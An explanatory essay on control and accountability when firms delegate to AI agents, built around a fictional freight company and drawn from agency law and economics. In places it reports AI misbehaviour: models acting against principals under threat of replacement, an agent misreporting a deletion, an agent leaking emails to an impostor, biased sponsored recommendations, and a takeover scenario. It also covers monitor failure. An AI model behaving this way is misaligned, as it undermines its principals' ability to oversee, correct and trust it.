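# Who is in control when people and firms act through AI agents

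## What it means to act through an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal someone has set for it, with little step-by-step direction. While a chatbot can draft an email about a late shipment, an agent can find another carrier, agree a price and book the truck. The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts is its principal, and handing the task over is delegation. People and firms delegate to save themselves work, which they can do only if they don't have to watch every step, so the principal gives up some control over what happens. It is harder to say how much control the principal gives up, and to whom, when software does the work than when a person does.

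The vocabulary comes from economics and law, where the agents were human. Stephen Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), wrote that an agency relationship arises when one party acts for another, or as the other's representative, in some domain of decisions. Employer and employee were among his examples, and so were the state and the governed. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, had something narrower in mind: a contract under which a principal engages another person to perform a service and, in doing so, delegates some authority to make decisions. (The legal definition is tighter again, and turns on consent and the principal's control.)

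An agent differs from a tool in having authority to decide. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws a similar line between AI tools and AI agents. Someone who uses an image generator picks the model, gives it a narrow task and stays more or less in full control. An AI agent takes an open-ended goal and works out the steps. Its developers start with a language model and add planning (breaking the goal into smaller tasks), memory (storing what it will need later) and tool use, which lets the agent call other software, for instance to search the web or make a payment, and so makes it possible for a mistake to cost money.

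### The freight company

Suppose the owner of a freight company lets an AI agent run her purchasing and routing. She tells it to keep deliveries on time and lower the cost per mile. The agent buys fuel, leases trailers, books space on other carriers' trucks and picks a route for every load. It closes a few thousand deals a day, most of them in seconds, and she reads a summary in the evening. She can switch the agent off at any moment, but she cannot follow the deals as they happen, and she cannot undo them afterward because a supplier who has accepted an order will hold the company to it.

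The freight company is fictional, but *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes a progressive transfer of decision authority from people to AI agents in supply chains. It treats authority as a continuum along which people and agents can share decisions. The worry about speed goes back to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener, quoted by Kolt, wrote about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the data to step in before it is complete. He advised being quite sure, before starting such a machine, that the purpose put into it is the one we really want. The freight company's use of agents has both features that troubled Wiener, speed and irrevocability.

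Companies other than the owner are also involved. The developer builds the AI system, the deployer puts it to work, and the user gives it a particular task. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a market in which one firm, the model provider, often trains the language model and another, the agent provider, turns it into a product. That product might be a purchasing agent for hauliers. The freight company deploys it, and a dispatcher who asks it to cover Friday's loads is its user. The agent may also start sub-agents, say one for each region, and pass them parts of the job.

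The principal in such a chain is not always obvious. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) allows that it may be the user, the designer or the company on whose behalf the system acts, and also applies the word to people whom the system merely affects. Kolt points out that for-profit companies build the most advanced agents, and that these agents do not by default show their users undivided loyalty. In the freight case, the principal is the owner (strictly, her company) because the agent buys and routes on her behalf, but she is not the only one with a say in how it behaves.

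### Three questions about control

"Who is in control?" can mean several things, and people switch between them. They may be asking about control over the system, meaning who can direct, correct or stop the AI. They may be asking about control over the outcome, meaning who decides which of several possible results comes about. Often they really want to know who must answer for the result, which is partly a moral matter and partly one of liability, the legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it.

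Suppose that one night the agent detects a shortage of refrigerated trailers and takes a one-year lease on every one within 300 miles. In the morning the owner reads the summary and switches the agent off. She had control over the system all along, because she could have stopped it at midnight if she had been awake and known of a reason to. The agent provider also had some control if it could suspend the account or change the software remotely.

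It is less clear who controlled the outcome. The choice between ten trailers and all of them was made overnight, and she did not know there was a choice to make. One could argue that she had settled the matter weeks earlier, when she set the goal and left the agent to pursue it. Much of the disagreement about AI agents is over whether that argument is right. The leasing firms will bill the company regardless of who picked the trailers.

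The answers can differ in other ways. Suppose a storm cuts the owner off for three days while the agent keeps running on its provider's servers. She cannot correct or stop it, but the trucks still go where she decided, because the agent follows the list she made before the storm of which loads should take which roads. Or suppose she sells the business a week after the agent leases the trailers. The new owner has to pay for the leases out of the company he has just bought, though he neither chose them nor could have stopped the agent from choosing them.

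Definitions of delegation differ in whether they include responsibility as well as authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), responsibility and accountability move along with the authority. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents verifiable identities, separates responsibility from authority. Ownership ties an agent to the human who is responsible for it, while delegation gives the agent a limited and temporary right to act. In its example, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission lapses after the second time, but she is the accountable owner throughout.

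Delegation is worth defining separately from the transfer of responsibility. Otherwise, the definition alone would imply that the owner of the freight company gives up some of her responsibility by switching the agent on, a claim that ought to need an argument.

### Why delegation is hard even between people

Even with a human purchasing manager instead of an AI agent, the owner cannot be sure when she hires him how well he knows the fuel market. Once he is at work, she cannot see whether he rang five suppliers or one. Economists call these problems hidden information and hidden action, a distinction they usually trace to Kenneth Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984). LaCroix also lists non-verifiability, which means the owner may see that the manager was careless but be unable to prove it to a court.

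A conflict of interest makes these problems worse, but LaCroix notes that between people it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble. In the idealised model, an owner with full information could write a contract that gets even a selfish manager to act as she wants. But if she lacks full information, even a manager who shares her goals exactly may do something she would have forbidden.

The usual remedy is to pay for results. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold mine owner who cannot see whether his miner works hard. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage (zero, for simplicity), the miner gains nothing by working hard, so he shirks, and the owner can expect $1,000. If the owner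 instead pays $100 for a good find and nothing for a poor one, the miner works hard and the owner can expect about $1,433 after the bonus. The bonus works even though the owner still cannot see the effort, because an extra one-in-three chance of $100 is worth more to the miner than avoiding the hard work.

Remedies like this cost something and seldom work completely. Jensen and Meckling gave the name agency costs to the sum of three items:

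- monitoring, which is what the principal spends on keeping the agent in line;
- bonding, which is what the agent spends on guaranteeing that he will not harm the principal, or that she will get compensation if he does;
- residual loss, which is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would have served her best.

Suppose the freight owner spends $40,000 a year on audits, her manager pays $5,000 for a policy that would reimburse her if he stole, and his choices still leave her $30,000 worse off than the best choices would have. The agency costs of the whole arrangement are $75,000, including the $5,000 the manager pays. More auditing would reduce the $30,000 residual loss, but past some point another dollar of auditing saves less than a dollar, so a sensible owner stops there and accepts the remaining loss.

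Jensen and Meckling wrote that because monitoring and bonding are costly, the manager of a corporation ends up with control over some of its resources, which he can use within limits to suit himself. This does not mean he has taken over the firm. When one person works through another, it is normal for the second to do some things the first would not have chosen. The same behavior in an AI agent therefore does not by itself settle who is in control.

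### What carries over to an AI agent

The problem of hidden information carries over to AI agents, and in some ways it gets worse. Kolt notes that a buyer often cannot tell beforehand whether a general-purpose agent can do a specialised job. Rauba and colleagues add that information can also be hidden between agents. Each agent works from a limited window of text, so anything a sub-agent reads but does not pass on stays hidden from both the agent above it and the owner.

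Hidden action remains a problem with AI agents, although they can be monitored more closely than people. Developers can build an agent to log everything it does, which a human purchasing manager would not accept, and Kolt observes that they can also read the intermediate steps of its reasoning. Rauba and colleagues are less hopeful about the reasoning, because an agent typically composes its explanation afterwards and the principal usually does not see the working behind it. If an agent makes several thousand deals a day, the log is also useful only to someone who has time to read it.

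Jensen and Meckling used "monitoring" broadly, to cover budget limits and operating rules as well as observation. Such limits and rules suit software fairly well, since a payment system can refuse every order above $50,000. Bonding is harder, because an AI agent owns nothing it could put up as a guarantee. One of the companies in the chain could give the guarantee instead, and Gabison and Xian argue that providers and users need contracts that divide up liability or compensation. They expect providers to resist open-ended liability, since a provider cannot foresee what its customers will do with the product. The owner still bears any remaining loss.

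The mine owner's bonus has no obvious counterpart for AI agents. It worked because the miner disliked effort and liked money. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who say that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers have set them to maximise. Sacking a human manager ends his authority, and the fear of it keeps him careful beforehand. Switching off an AI agent also ends its authority, but the prospect has no obvious effect on how carefully the agent leases trailers. Developers could try to build in such concerns, but Kolt thinks this might backfire, because an agent that valued its own funds would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Incentives also wouldn't help in the many cases where an agent makes a mistake because it has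 met a situation unlike anything in its training.

Researchers disagree about whether AI agents have goals of their own that incentives could appeal to. LaCroix holds that they have no inherent values, and that they diverge from their principals because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in simulated settings in which models under imminent threat of replacement acted against their principals' aims, and conclude that economists' tools for self-interested agents do apply. The experiments give reason to doubt that an AI agent's goals are always just a flawed version of its principal's, but they are much weaker evidence that rewards or threats would bring those goals back into line.

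### What turns on the answer

The owner of the freight company may not care much who was in control of the trailer leases, since she pays either way, but the question matters a great deal when the stakes are larger. Suppose a head of government orders a large group of AI agents to keep him in office, and they succeed through steps that his staff cannot follow and nobody can later reverse. If he was in control, he used AI to seize power, but if control had passed to the agents, the same events were an AI takeover that he set off.

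The two descriptions call for different precautions. To guard against the usurper, one would want limits on what any one person can order AI systems to do, and perhaps systems that refuse some orders. To guard against a takeover by AI, one would want systems that people can reliably correct and stop. These precautions can conflict, because an agent that always obeys its principal is less dangerous in itself but more useful to a tyrant.

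There are four main views of who is in control. The first is that control lies with whoever has the right to instruct and dismiss the agent, whether or not she uses that right. The second is that it lies with whoever actually makes the decisions, which may be the agent. The third is that a principal is in control as long as the agent follows her wishes and would act differently if her wishes changed. The fourth is that past a certain point the AI system itself is in control, whatever formal rights its principal still has.

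## The view that control lies with whoever may instruct and dismiss the agent

On the first view, the owner of the freight company was in control of the trailer leases even though she was asleep when the agent took them out. She could have told it beforehand how many trailers to take, and could have switched it off. It was acting for her company only because she let it. On this view, she was much like a ship's captain, who still commands the ship while he is asleep and the mate steers.

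The best support for this view comes from agency law, the rules on when one person's acts count legally as another's. Courts have long decided what a merchant owes on a deal that someone else made for him in another town, and the answer depends in large part on who had the right to give the orders.

### The right of control

Judges have made most of US agency law, and it differs from state to state. The usual summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). The institute is an association of judges, lawyers and law professors. Courts often follow its summaries but don't have to.

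Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, so the agent must put the principal's interests before his own. The relationship arises when the principal "manifests assent" that the agent will act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent agrees to do so.

Courts take "control" here to mean the right to direct the agent, whether or not the principal uses it. *Henderson v. Charles E. Smith Management* (1989) concerned injuries and the upkeep of boilers. The plaintiffs argued that the management firm was not the agent of a company called Brandywine, because Brandywine had not actually controlled the firm's decisions about the boilers. The judges rejected that test and asked whether Brandywine had the right to control those decisions. Because the parties disagreed about the facts, the judges held that a lower court should not have settled the matter without a trial.

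Other courts use a looser test, under which either actual control or the right to control is enough. The Ninth Circuit's *4.4 Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction, describes an agent as someone subject to another's "control or right to control" over how he does the work. The *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* (1958) used nearly the same words about employers. Under the usual test described by an Arizona court in *Tarron v. Bowen Machine & Fabricating Inc* (2010), an employer that has contracted a worker out to another firm may still be liable for the worker's negligence if it controlled the harmful act or kept a right to control it.

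There are good reasons to count the right to instruct and dismiss an agent as control even when nobody uses it. If control existed only while someone exercised it, a principal could get rid of it by not supervising the agent. Dalley writes in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law enables principals to act through agents and also ensures that they do not escape the consequences of their choices by doing so.

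Delegation would also make little sense under any other rule, because an owner who had to step into every deal to stay in control of it would be doing her manager's job. Principals have never had complete control over the people who work for them. Kolt quotes a comment to section 1.01: "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands."

Not intervening can also be a decision. Suppose the owner hears at dinner that her purchasing manager plans to lease ten trailers in the morning, and she says nothing. She knew she could stop him, so most people would say she had agreed to the leases. The overnight leases are a harder case because she did not know there was anything to stop.

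### Deals the owner never sees

An agent can commit the principal to a deal if he has one of several kinds of authority. Under the American Law Institute's definition, he has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to him, that she wishes him to do what he is doing. The belief must be reasonable when he acts, but it can turn out to be wrong.

No principal can spell everything out, so actual authority includes an implied authority to fill the gaps. In an example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), a boss tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays a courier $150, when two others would have charged $100 and $75. He probably had the authority, since the job was urgent and the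 boss had set no limit. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) varies the case by giving the assistant a budget of $100. If he spends $150 anyway, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

If the freight company had used a human purchasing manager instead of an AI agent, the owner's instructions to keep deliveries on time and lower the cost per mile would surely have given him implied authority to lease some refrigerated trailers in a shortage. It is doubtful that this authority would have covered leasing every refrigerated trailer within 300 miles for a year. A court would ask whether a sensible manager who knew what he knew would have thought the owner wanted this. If she had told him to do whatever it took to keep the cold loads moving, the answer might be yes, and she would be bound by a reasonable choice even if she later regretted it.

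Sub-agents need authority as well. According to Kolt, an agent may normally appoint a sub-agent only if he reasonably believes that the principal consents, based on something she has conveyed, or if there is an emergency and he cannot reach her. An owner who is willing to let her AI agent start a sub-agent for each region would do well to tell it so in advance.

An agent has apparent authority when a supplier reasonably believes, because of something the company said or did, that the agent may act for the company. Suppose the owner wrote to the leasing firms to say that her new purchasing system would be placing orders, and then paid for a dozen orders without complaint. She later privately limits the system to ten trailers a night, but it orders forty from a firm that doesn't know about the limit. If a human manager had done this, the company would have to honour the lease, unless the order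 was so strange that any sensible dealer would have rung the owner first.

Desai and Riedl explain why it would be worse to let the owner out of the contract, even though she had forbidden it. If principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the foolish ones, nobody could safely deal with an agent, and principals would lose the benefit of having one. The owner could also have protected herself, since she chose how to present the system to the leasing firms and could have told them about the limit.

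If the agent had neither kind of authority, the company can still adopt the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The deal then has the same effect as if the company had authorised it from the start. The company can ratify in words, or by doing something that only makes sense if it accepts the deal, such as sending drivers to collect the trailers and load them with fish. But it has to know the important facts, and it must accept or reject a single transaction as a whole, so it can't keep thirty cheap trailers and refuse ten expensive ones under the same lease.

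Ratification fits the first view well in the trailer case, because the owner has a real decision to make in the morning. It fits the company's ordinary business less well, because she reads a summary of several thousand deals and her bank pays the invoices automatically. It would be odd to say that she ratifies a fuel contract she has never heard of when the bank pays for it.

### Contracts that no person has read

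These rules were developed for human agents, but US law also has a rule written for software. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step.

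Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human being. So if the freight company's agent and another carrier's pricing program settle on a rate overnight, the two companies can have a contract before anyone at either company knows about it.

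A contract usually requires that the parties intend to make one, and it isn't obvious who had that intention when the agent acted at three in the morning. The drafters wrote in their official comments that the intention comes from programming and using the machine. The owner formed her intention when she set the agent to work and connected it to the company's account, and she didn't need to form a new one for each load.

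This is very close to the first view of control. On both accounts, the owner's earlier decision to put the agent to work ties her to the night's business. But the statute gives the view only limited support. It establishes that a contract may exist even if no person reviewed it, but ordinary contract law still determines whether one does exist and what happens if there was a mistake. Its drafters also had in mind programs that followed fixed rules. They described an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, but allowed that programs might one day act autonomously and that courts could then adapt the definition.

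### A power that works without anyone using it

Courts treat an unused right to instruct or dismiss an agent as a form of control, but their rulings don't show that the right affects what the agent does. The best evidence on this comes from political scientists who study how legislatures deal with government agencies.

During the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, became much more ambitious, proposing rules for whole industries. Congress seemed to pay it little attention. At the end of the decade, Congress turned against the commission and cut back its powers. Many observers concluded that the agency had been out of control for years and that Congress had finally noticed.

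Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983) that an agency under firm congressional control would face few hearings and reprimands. Congress sets the Federal Trade Commission's budget and can rewrite the statutes it enforces, and the commission's officials know this. If they work out what the relevant committee wants and supply it, the committee seldom has to act.

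To test this, Weingast and Moran compared the mix of cases the commission brought from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s with the politics of the senators on the subcommittee that oversaw it. They measured those politics using the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives members of Congress for their votes. The mix changed with the subcommittee's scores and with the commission's budget. Weingast and Moran also pointed out that by the late 1970s most of the senators who had wanted an activist commission had left the subcommittee. On their reading, the commission had been doing what one group of senators wanted when another group replaced them, and it had never defied its overseers.

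Terry Moe objected in *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987) that Weingast and Moran had left out too many other influences, among them the president, who appoints the commissioners. A match between the senators' politics and the commission's cases is some evidence that the senators were in control, but the senators and the commission could both have been responding to public opinion.

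In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz explained how a legislature that seems to neglect oversight might still be well informed because it relies on others to report problems. They compared two ways of watching an agency. In a "police patrol", members of Congress examine a sample of the agency's decisions themselves, looking for trouble. With "fire alarms", they set up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can examine what the agency does, complain about it and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members would usually prefer alarms, since on patrol they would spend most of their time on decisions that nobody minds, while other people do much of the work of raising an alarm.

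The freight owner could use both. She might patrol by checking fifty deals every Friday, and set up alarms by giving customers and drivers a number to ring and asking her bank to query unusual payments. If nobody rings, she can do other work.

But an alarm works only if somebody who notices the problem has a reason to report it. A customer whose strawberries arrive warm will ring to complain. On the night of the trailer leases, the leasing firms knew about the orders, but they welcomed the business and had no reason to report it. The bank would have noticed nothing until the first payments fell due. McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about decisions that hurt organised groups of voters, and their argument is weaker where the principal is the only victim.

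### When perfect control and no control look the same

The argument about Congress implies that a committee never has to punish officials who anticipate its every wish. But a committee that has lost all control over officials, or has stopped caring, never punishes them either. An observer who counts hearings and reprimands will find none in either case, so the count can't show whether the committee is in control. Economists and political scientists call this observational equivalence.

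The freight owner could be in either position. Suppose she doesn't overrule her agent for a year. It may have learned her preferences so well that she has no reason to overrule it, or she may have stopped reading the summaries. Her record of interventions and her legal right to intervene are the same in both cases, so neither supporters of the first view nor its critics can use that record to prove whether she was in control.

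One way to tell the cases apart is to see whether the agent's behavior changes when the principal changes her mind. Weingast and Moran could do this because the subcommittee's membership changed, and the commission's work changed with it. The owner could try something similar by telling the agent in March that she now cares more about punctuality than cost, and checking in April whether it has started to pay for faster routes.

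Even if Weingast and Moran were right about the commission, their explanation applies only partly to AI agents. Officials anticipate what Congress wants because they care about their budgets, powers and careers. The prospect of dismissal has no obvious effect of that kind on software. An AI agent may still anticipate what its principal would want, but because developers trained it to, not because the principal can dismiss it.

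The agent's provider, however, does not want to lose customers, and it would have good reason to make the product more cautious if enough hauliers cancelled after a bad week of leases. Kolt cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, who argue that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage and could possibly train their agents to take it into account. The owner's right to dismiss the agent could therefore influence its behavior through the provider. That influence is slow, though, and it is weak if she is one customer among thousands. It also depends on whether she could switch to another product.

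### Whether the owner can assess, instruct and terminate

The comparison with the sleeping captain leaves out that a captain can wake up, see where the ship is heading and give an order that the crew will carry out. Similarly, under comment f(1) to section 1.01, which Desai and Riedl quote, a principal has a right of control only if she "retains the capacity throughout the relationship" to assess how the agent is doing, to give it instructions, and to dismiss it by withdrawing its authority. So even on the legal view, an owner who is entitled to do these things must also remain able to do them.

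She can assess the agent only to a limited extent. If it closes 3,000 deals in a day, reviewing each one for thirty seconds would take her 25 hours. She can instead look at totals, such as fuel costs and late deliveries, as many owners do when they judge human managers. These may be enough for her to judge whether the agent is worth its cost, but she can't tell from them whether it is taking risks that haven't gone wrong yet.

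She could ask the agent, as she would ask a manager, but its answers may be unreliable. Cheong, Hua and colleagues review the evidence in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. In one case, taken from Shapira and colleagues (2026), an AI agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but it was still using the text of the current session, which contained them. The agent had no accurate picture of what it still held, and does not seem to have been lying. Cheong and colleagues also cite a study by Bai and colleagues (2026) of what coding agents cost to run. Users pay for the amount of text a model processes. This amount varied up to thirtyfold between runs of the same task, and the models underestimated it when asked beforehand.

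Another AI system could check the agent's work as fast as the agent does it. Kolt calls this promising but potentially perilous, because the monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent, and people who trust the monitor may watch the agent less closely. An owner who relies on a monitor also has to assess it.

The owner can type a new instruction whenever she likes, but the comment would mean little if the agent could not follow it. Cheong and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which leading models missed more of a user's constraints as these grew more complicated, and did worse when acting as agents. Models have improved quickly since then, so the failure rates are probably out of date. This kind of failure still matters to the owner, because her rules for the agent will tend to get longer with every mishap.

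People other than the principal can also instruct the agent, because software that reads emails and web pages cannot reliably distinguish its principal's words from anyone else's. In another case from Shapira and colleagues, an outsider copied someone's display name in a new channel and got administrator access. In a third, an agent gave 124 emails containing sensitive personal details to someone other than its owner, who had said the request was urgent. A human purchasing manager can also fall for a forged note, but he has usually met his boss and so has a better chance of spotting one.

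The provider's say over the agent is more lasting. Cheong and colleagues note that model trainers, hosts and application developers all shape what an agent does, through training, hidden instructions and safety filters that the user cannot see or change. If the provider has told the agent never to book carriers with poor safety records and the freight owner orders it to book one, it will probably refuse. The rule may be excellent, but it means that more than one party may instruct the agent and that the owner does not have the final say. She can cancel her subscription, but the provider can also close her account. If control lies with whoever may instruct and dismiss the agent, some of it therefore seems to lie with the provider.

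Some simpler limits don't depend on the agent's obedience. Desai and Riedl stress that AI agents do business through APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another, and the receiving program can reject a request. If the company's payment service accepts no lease longer than a month, it doesn't matter how the agent interprets its instructions. But such limits block only what somebody thought of in advance, and the owner did not foresee that her agent might try to take every refrigerated trailer in the region.

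Of the capacities in the comment, the owner most clearly has the power to terminate, since she can switch the agent off at any moment. It would be different if stopping it left a hundred loaded trucks without routes. Kolt warns that ending an AI agent may be too disruptive where a lot depends on it, or may fail if the agent can resist. Even if the agent doesn't resist, sub-agents and other leftover processes can be a problem. Cheong and colleagues report that one agent started background processes with no condition for ending. It could describe the risk when asked about such processes in general, but did nothing about the ones it had created.

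An owner can revoke an agent's authority without stopping the agent. If she withdraws its mandate but forgets to disconnect it, suppliers who haven't been told may still be entitled to treat its orders as hers. A human agent gives her some protection. Kolt notes that the agent's authority can lapse without a word from her, when things have changed so much that he ought to realise she would no longer want him to continue. If a flood closed every road in the state, a human manager would stop booking trucks, but an AI agent might stop only if it recognised what the flood meant for its orders.

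In law, terminating an agent ends its power to make new deals but leaves existing ones in force, as has always been the case with human agents. The owner's inability to undo the leases therefore does not mean she lacked the legal right of control. But that right can leave a lot outside her control when an agent can do as much damage in a night as a human agent could in a year.

### Whether agency law applies to software at all

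Many lawyers think it is a mistake to apply rules about people to a program, as the argument so far has done. Kolt describes an apparent consensus that an AI agent cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute took that position in a comment on who can be a principal or an agent. It wrote that both must be persons, or organisations with legal capacity, and that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The drafters included the words "at present", which leaves room for a different rule later.

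Scholars have argued for decades about whether agency law should apply to software. Kolt cites John Fischer, who wrote in 1997 that when a principal uses a computer in the same way as a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer made a related point in 2018: agency law already allows for agents who use their discretion and sometimes go against their instructions, so unpredictable software does not pose a new problem. Anthony Bellia had taken the opposite view in 2001, writing that the relationship between a person and a bot with actual authority would be "unrecognizable as one of principal-agent". Kolt suggests that the two views could be reconciled by treating agency as a matter of degree, with the case for applying agency law growing stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. But he also quotes Simon Chesterman, who thinks that agency law stops being useful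 when software becomes more autonomous. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority, so liability for those acts falls on the agent, and an AI agent cannot be held liable.

Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent, unlike software, agrees to be under the principal's control. This difference alone need not trouble someone who holds the first view, since a driver can control a van even though a van can't consent. But the owner does lose the undertaking that comes with a person's consent. A manager who has agreed to follow the owner's orders has a duty to do so, and the owner can sue him if he doesn't.

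The missing duty of loyalty matters more. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who asks an AI agent for an item under $500. The agent finds one at $425 and another at $450, and picks the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has an arrangement with the seller. A human agent who did this would have broken his duty. The shopper may never learn of the cheaper offer. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. The freight company's agent could easily have the same bias towards one brand of fuel card.

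Loyalty matters to control because it lets a principal give shorter instructions. According to a comment that Kolt quotes, a principal whose agent owed her no loyalty would need longer and more exact instructions, to close every gap he might exploit. The owner can give a loyal manager a one-line order and leave him alone because he must fill the gaps in her favour. This is much of the reason it was reasonable to count her unused right to instruct and dismiss him as control. If an agent owes her no loyalty, she gives up more control by leaving it alone.

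Cheong and colleagues examine the main duties of an agent in US law (loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience) and conclude that AI agents can meet none of them reliably. Desai and Riedl agree that courts should not simply apply agency law to AI agents, but they are more hopeful. They treat the law as a list of harms and look for ways to design software that avoids them. Developers can turn authority into a set of technical permissions and make loyalty one of the aims of training. This is a sensible programme that would bring the owner closer to the position of a principal with a good human agent. Until developers have carried it out, she has the right to give orders but lacks much of what usually makes that right effective.

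### Binding the company without a legal agent

Leasing firms seeking payment could reply that a company can be bound by what its software does even if the software is not an agent in law. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, holds that the legal agent, if there is one, is the party that deploys the AI system. In its main example, a fictional literary agency called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch authors' books to publishers. The author is the principal, and LitAI is her agent and is fully responsible for what its software does. The AI agent can't be LitAI's sub-agent, because a sub-agent must be able to answer to the author personally.

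The freight company is in a simpler position than the author. In another of the paper's examples, a person uses an AI coding tool to update his own blog. There is no agency relationship, because the tool works under his name. The freight company's agent likewise places orders in the company's name and through its account. Under section 14, those orders can make contracts without a court having to decide whether the software consented to anything or was loyal to anyone.

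Suppliers may even have less to argue about when they deal with an AI agent than when they deal with a person. Desai and Riedl explain that a human agent who hides the fact that he is buying for someone else becomes a party to the contract himself, because the seller was relying on him. Software can't be a party, so a seller who has dealt with an unidentified AI agent has to find the person or company that was using it, and can pursue nobody else under the contract.

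This reply explains why the contracts bind the company, but it gives less support to the claim that the owner was in control. If the agent is her company's instrument, the company is bound because it used the instrument to do business. A court could hold that the company owes the rent on the trailers even if she could no longer assess, instruct or terminate the agent. The claim that she was in control therefore has to rest on what she could actually do. She could set limits for the agent, judge it by its results and stop it from acting in future, which gave her a good deal of control over the system. She had much less control over that night's choice of trailers. She could have ruled the purchase out in advance, but only if it had occurred to her that the agent might make it.

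## The view that control lies with whoever in fact decides

On the night of the trailer leases, the AI agent noticed the shortage, compared ways to deal with it and picked one. The owner of the freight company could have overruled it, but she was asleep. On the second view, the agent controlled that outcome because it made the choice, even though she had the right to make it.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In large organisations, different people often hold the two. Shareholders have limited control over a company's board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who noted that a bureaucracy's officials can have substantial control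 over it without owning any of it.

### How an uninformed principal comes to approve

Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, an agent and at least three possible projects, which look identical at first. Each project has a separate payoff for the principal and the agent, and each party would do very badly under at least one project. They can also do nothing, which is worth zero to both. For the freight owner, the projects might be different ways of covering next month's frozen loads, such as leasing ten trailers, leasing every trailer in the region or paying another carrier to take the work.

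First, the principal decides who has the right to choose a project. Suppose she keeps it. She and the agent then each try to find out what the projects are worth. She learns the worth of every project with probability E, and he does with probability e; otherwise, each learns nothing. The agent tells her as much of what he has learned as he likes, and she chooses.

If the principal has learned the payoffs, she picks her favourite project and doesn't need the agent's advice. If she hasn't, she won't pick one at random, because she might get the very bad one. But if the agent has learned the payoffs and recommends his own favourite, she can still say no, but she does best to approve it. It may not be her favourite, but she can expect to get something from it, and without his recommendation she would do nothing and get zero. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping.

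So the agent has real authority when he is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. To work out how well she does, let B be what her best project is worth to her. The agent's favourite is worth aB to her on average, where a is a number between zero and one that measures congruence, or how far his choices suit her. If a is 0.8, she can expect 80% of what she would have got from her own best choice. She gets B with probability E and aB with probability (1 − E)e, so before the cost of anyone's effort her expected benefit is

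B[E + (1 − E)ea].

### Losing the decisions but keeping the benefit

Suppose the owner starts with a human purchasing manager and knows the market better than he does. The owner learns the payoffs 90% of the time, and the manager learns them half the time. The manager decides only when he is informed and she is not, which happens 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5).

She then replaces him with an AI agent that closes several thousand deals a day. She now understands 2% of the choices well enough to make them herself, and the agent understands 98% of them. It decides 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, of the time. Her expected benefit depends on the congruence:

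| | How often the agent decides | Her benefit if a = 0.95 | Her benefit if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager (E = 0.9, e = 0.5) | 5% | 0.95B | 0.92B |
| AI agent (E = 0.02, e = 0.98) | 96% | 0.93B | 0.31B |

If congruence is high, the principal does almost as well when she decides next to nothing as when she decides nearly everything, so a good result doesn't show that she was in control. With low congruence, she loses about two thirds of what she could have had, and she may not notice. To calculate this loss from her accounts, she would have to know B, the amount the best choices would have earned, but in 98% of cases she doesn't know what the best choice was.

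### Why principals check less as agents improve

In the model, the principal chooses how hard to look, so E is not fixed. She gets B if she is informed and can expect aeB if she isn't, so she gains (1 − ae)B by becoming informed. With congruence at a = 0.95, that gain is about 0.53B when the agent is informed half the time (e = 0.5), but only about 0.07B when the agent is informed 98% of the time (e = 0.98). In the second case she would be sensible to look much less hard, and when she does, the agent decides more often.

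This is reasonable as long as she is right about the congruence. If it were 0.3, becoming informed would be worth 0.71B to her even with the better agent, and she should check a great deal. She would lose a lot by believing it is 0.95 when it is 0.3, and an owner who has stopped checking is unlikely to discover the mistake.

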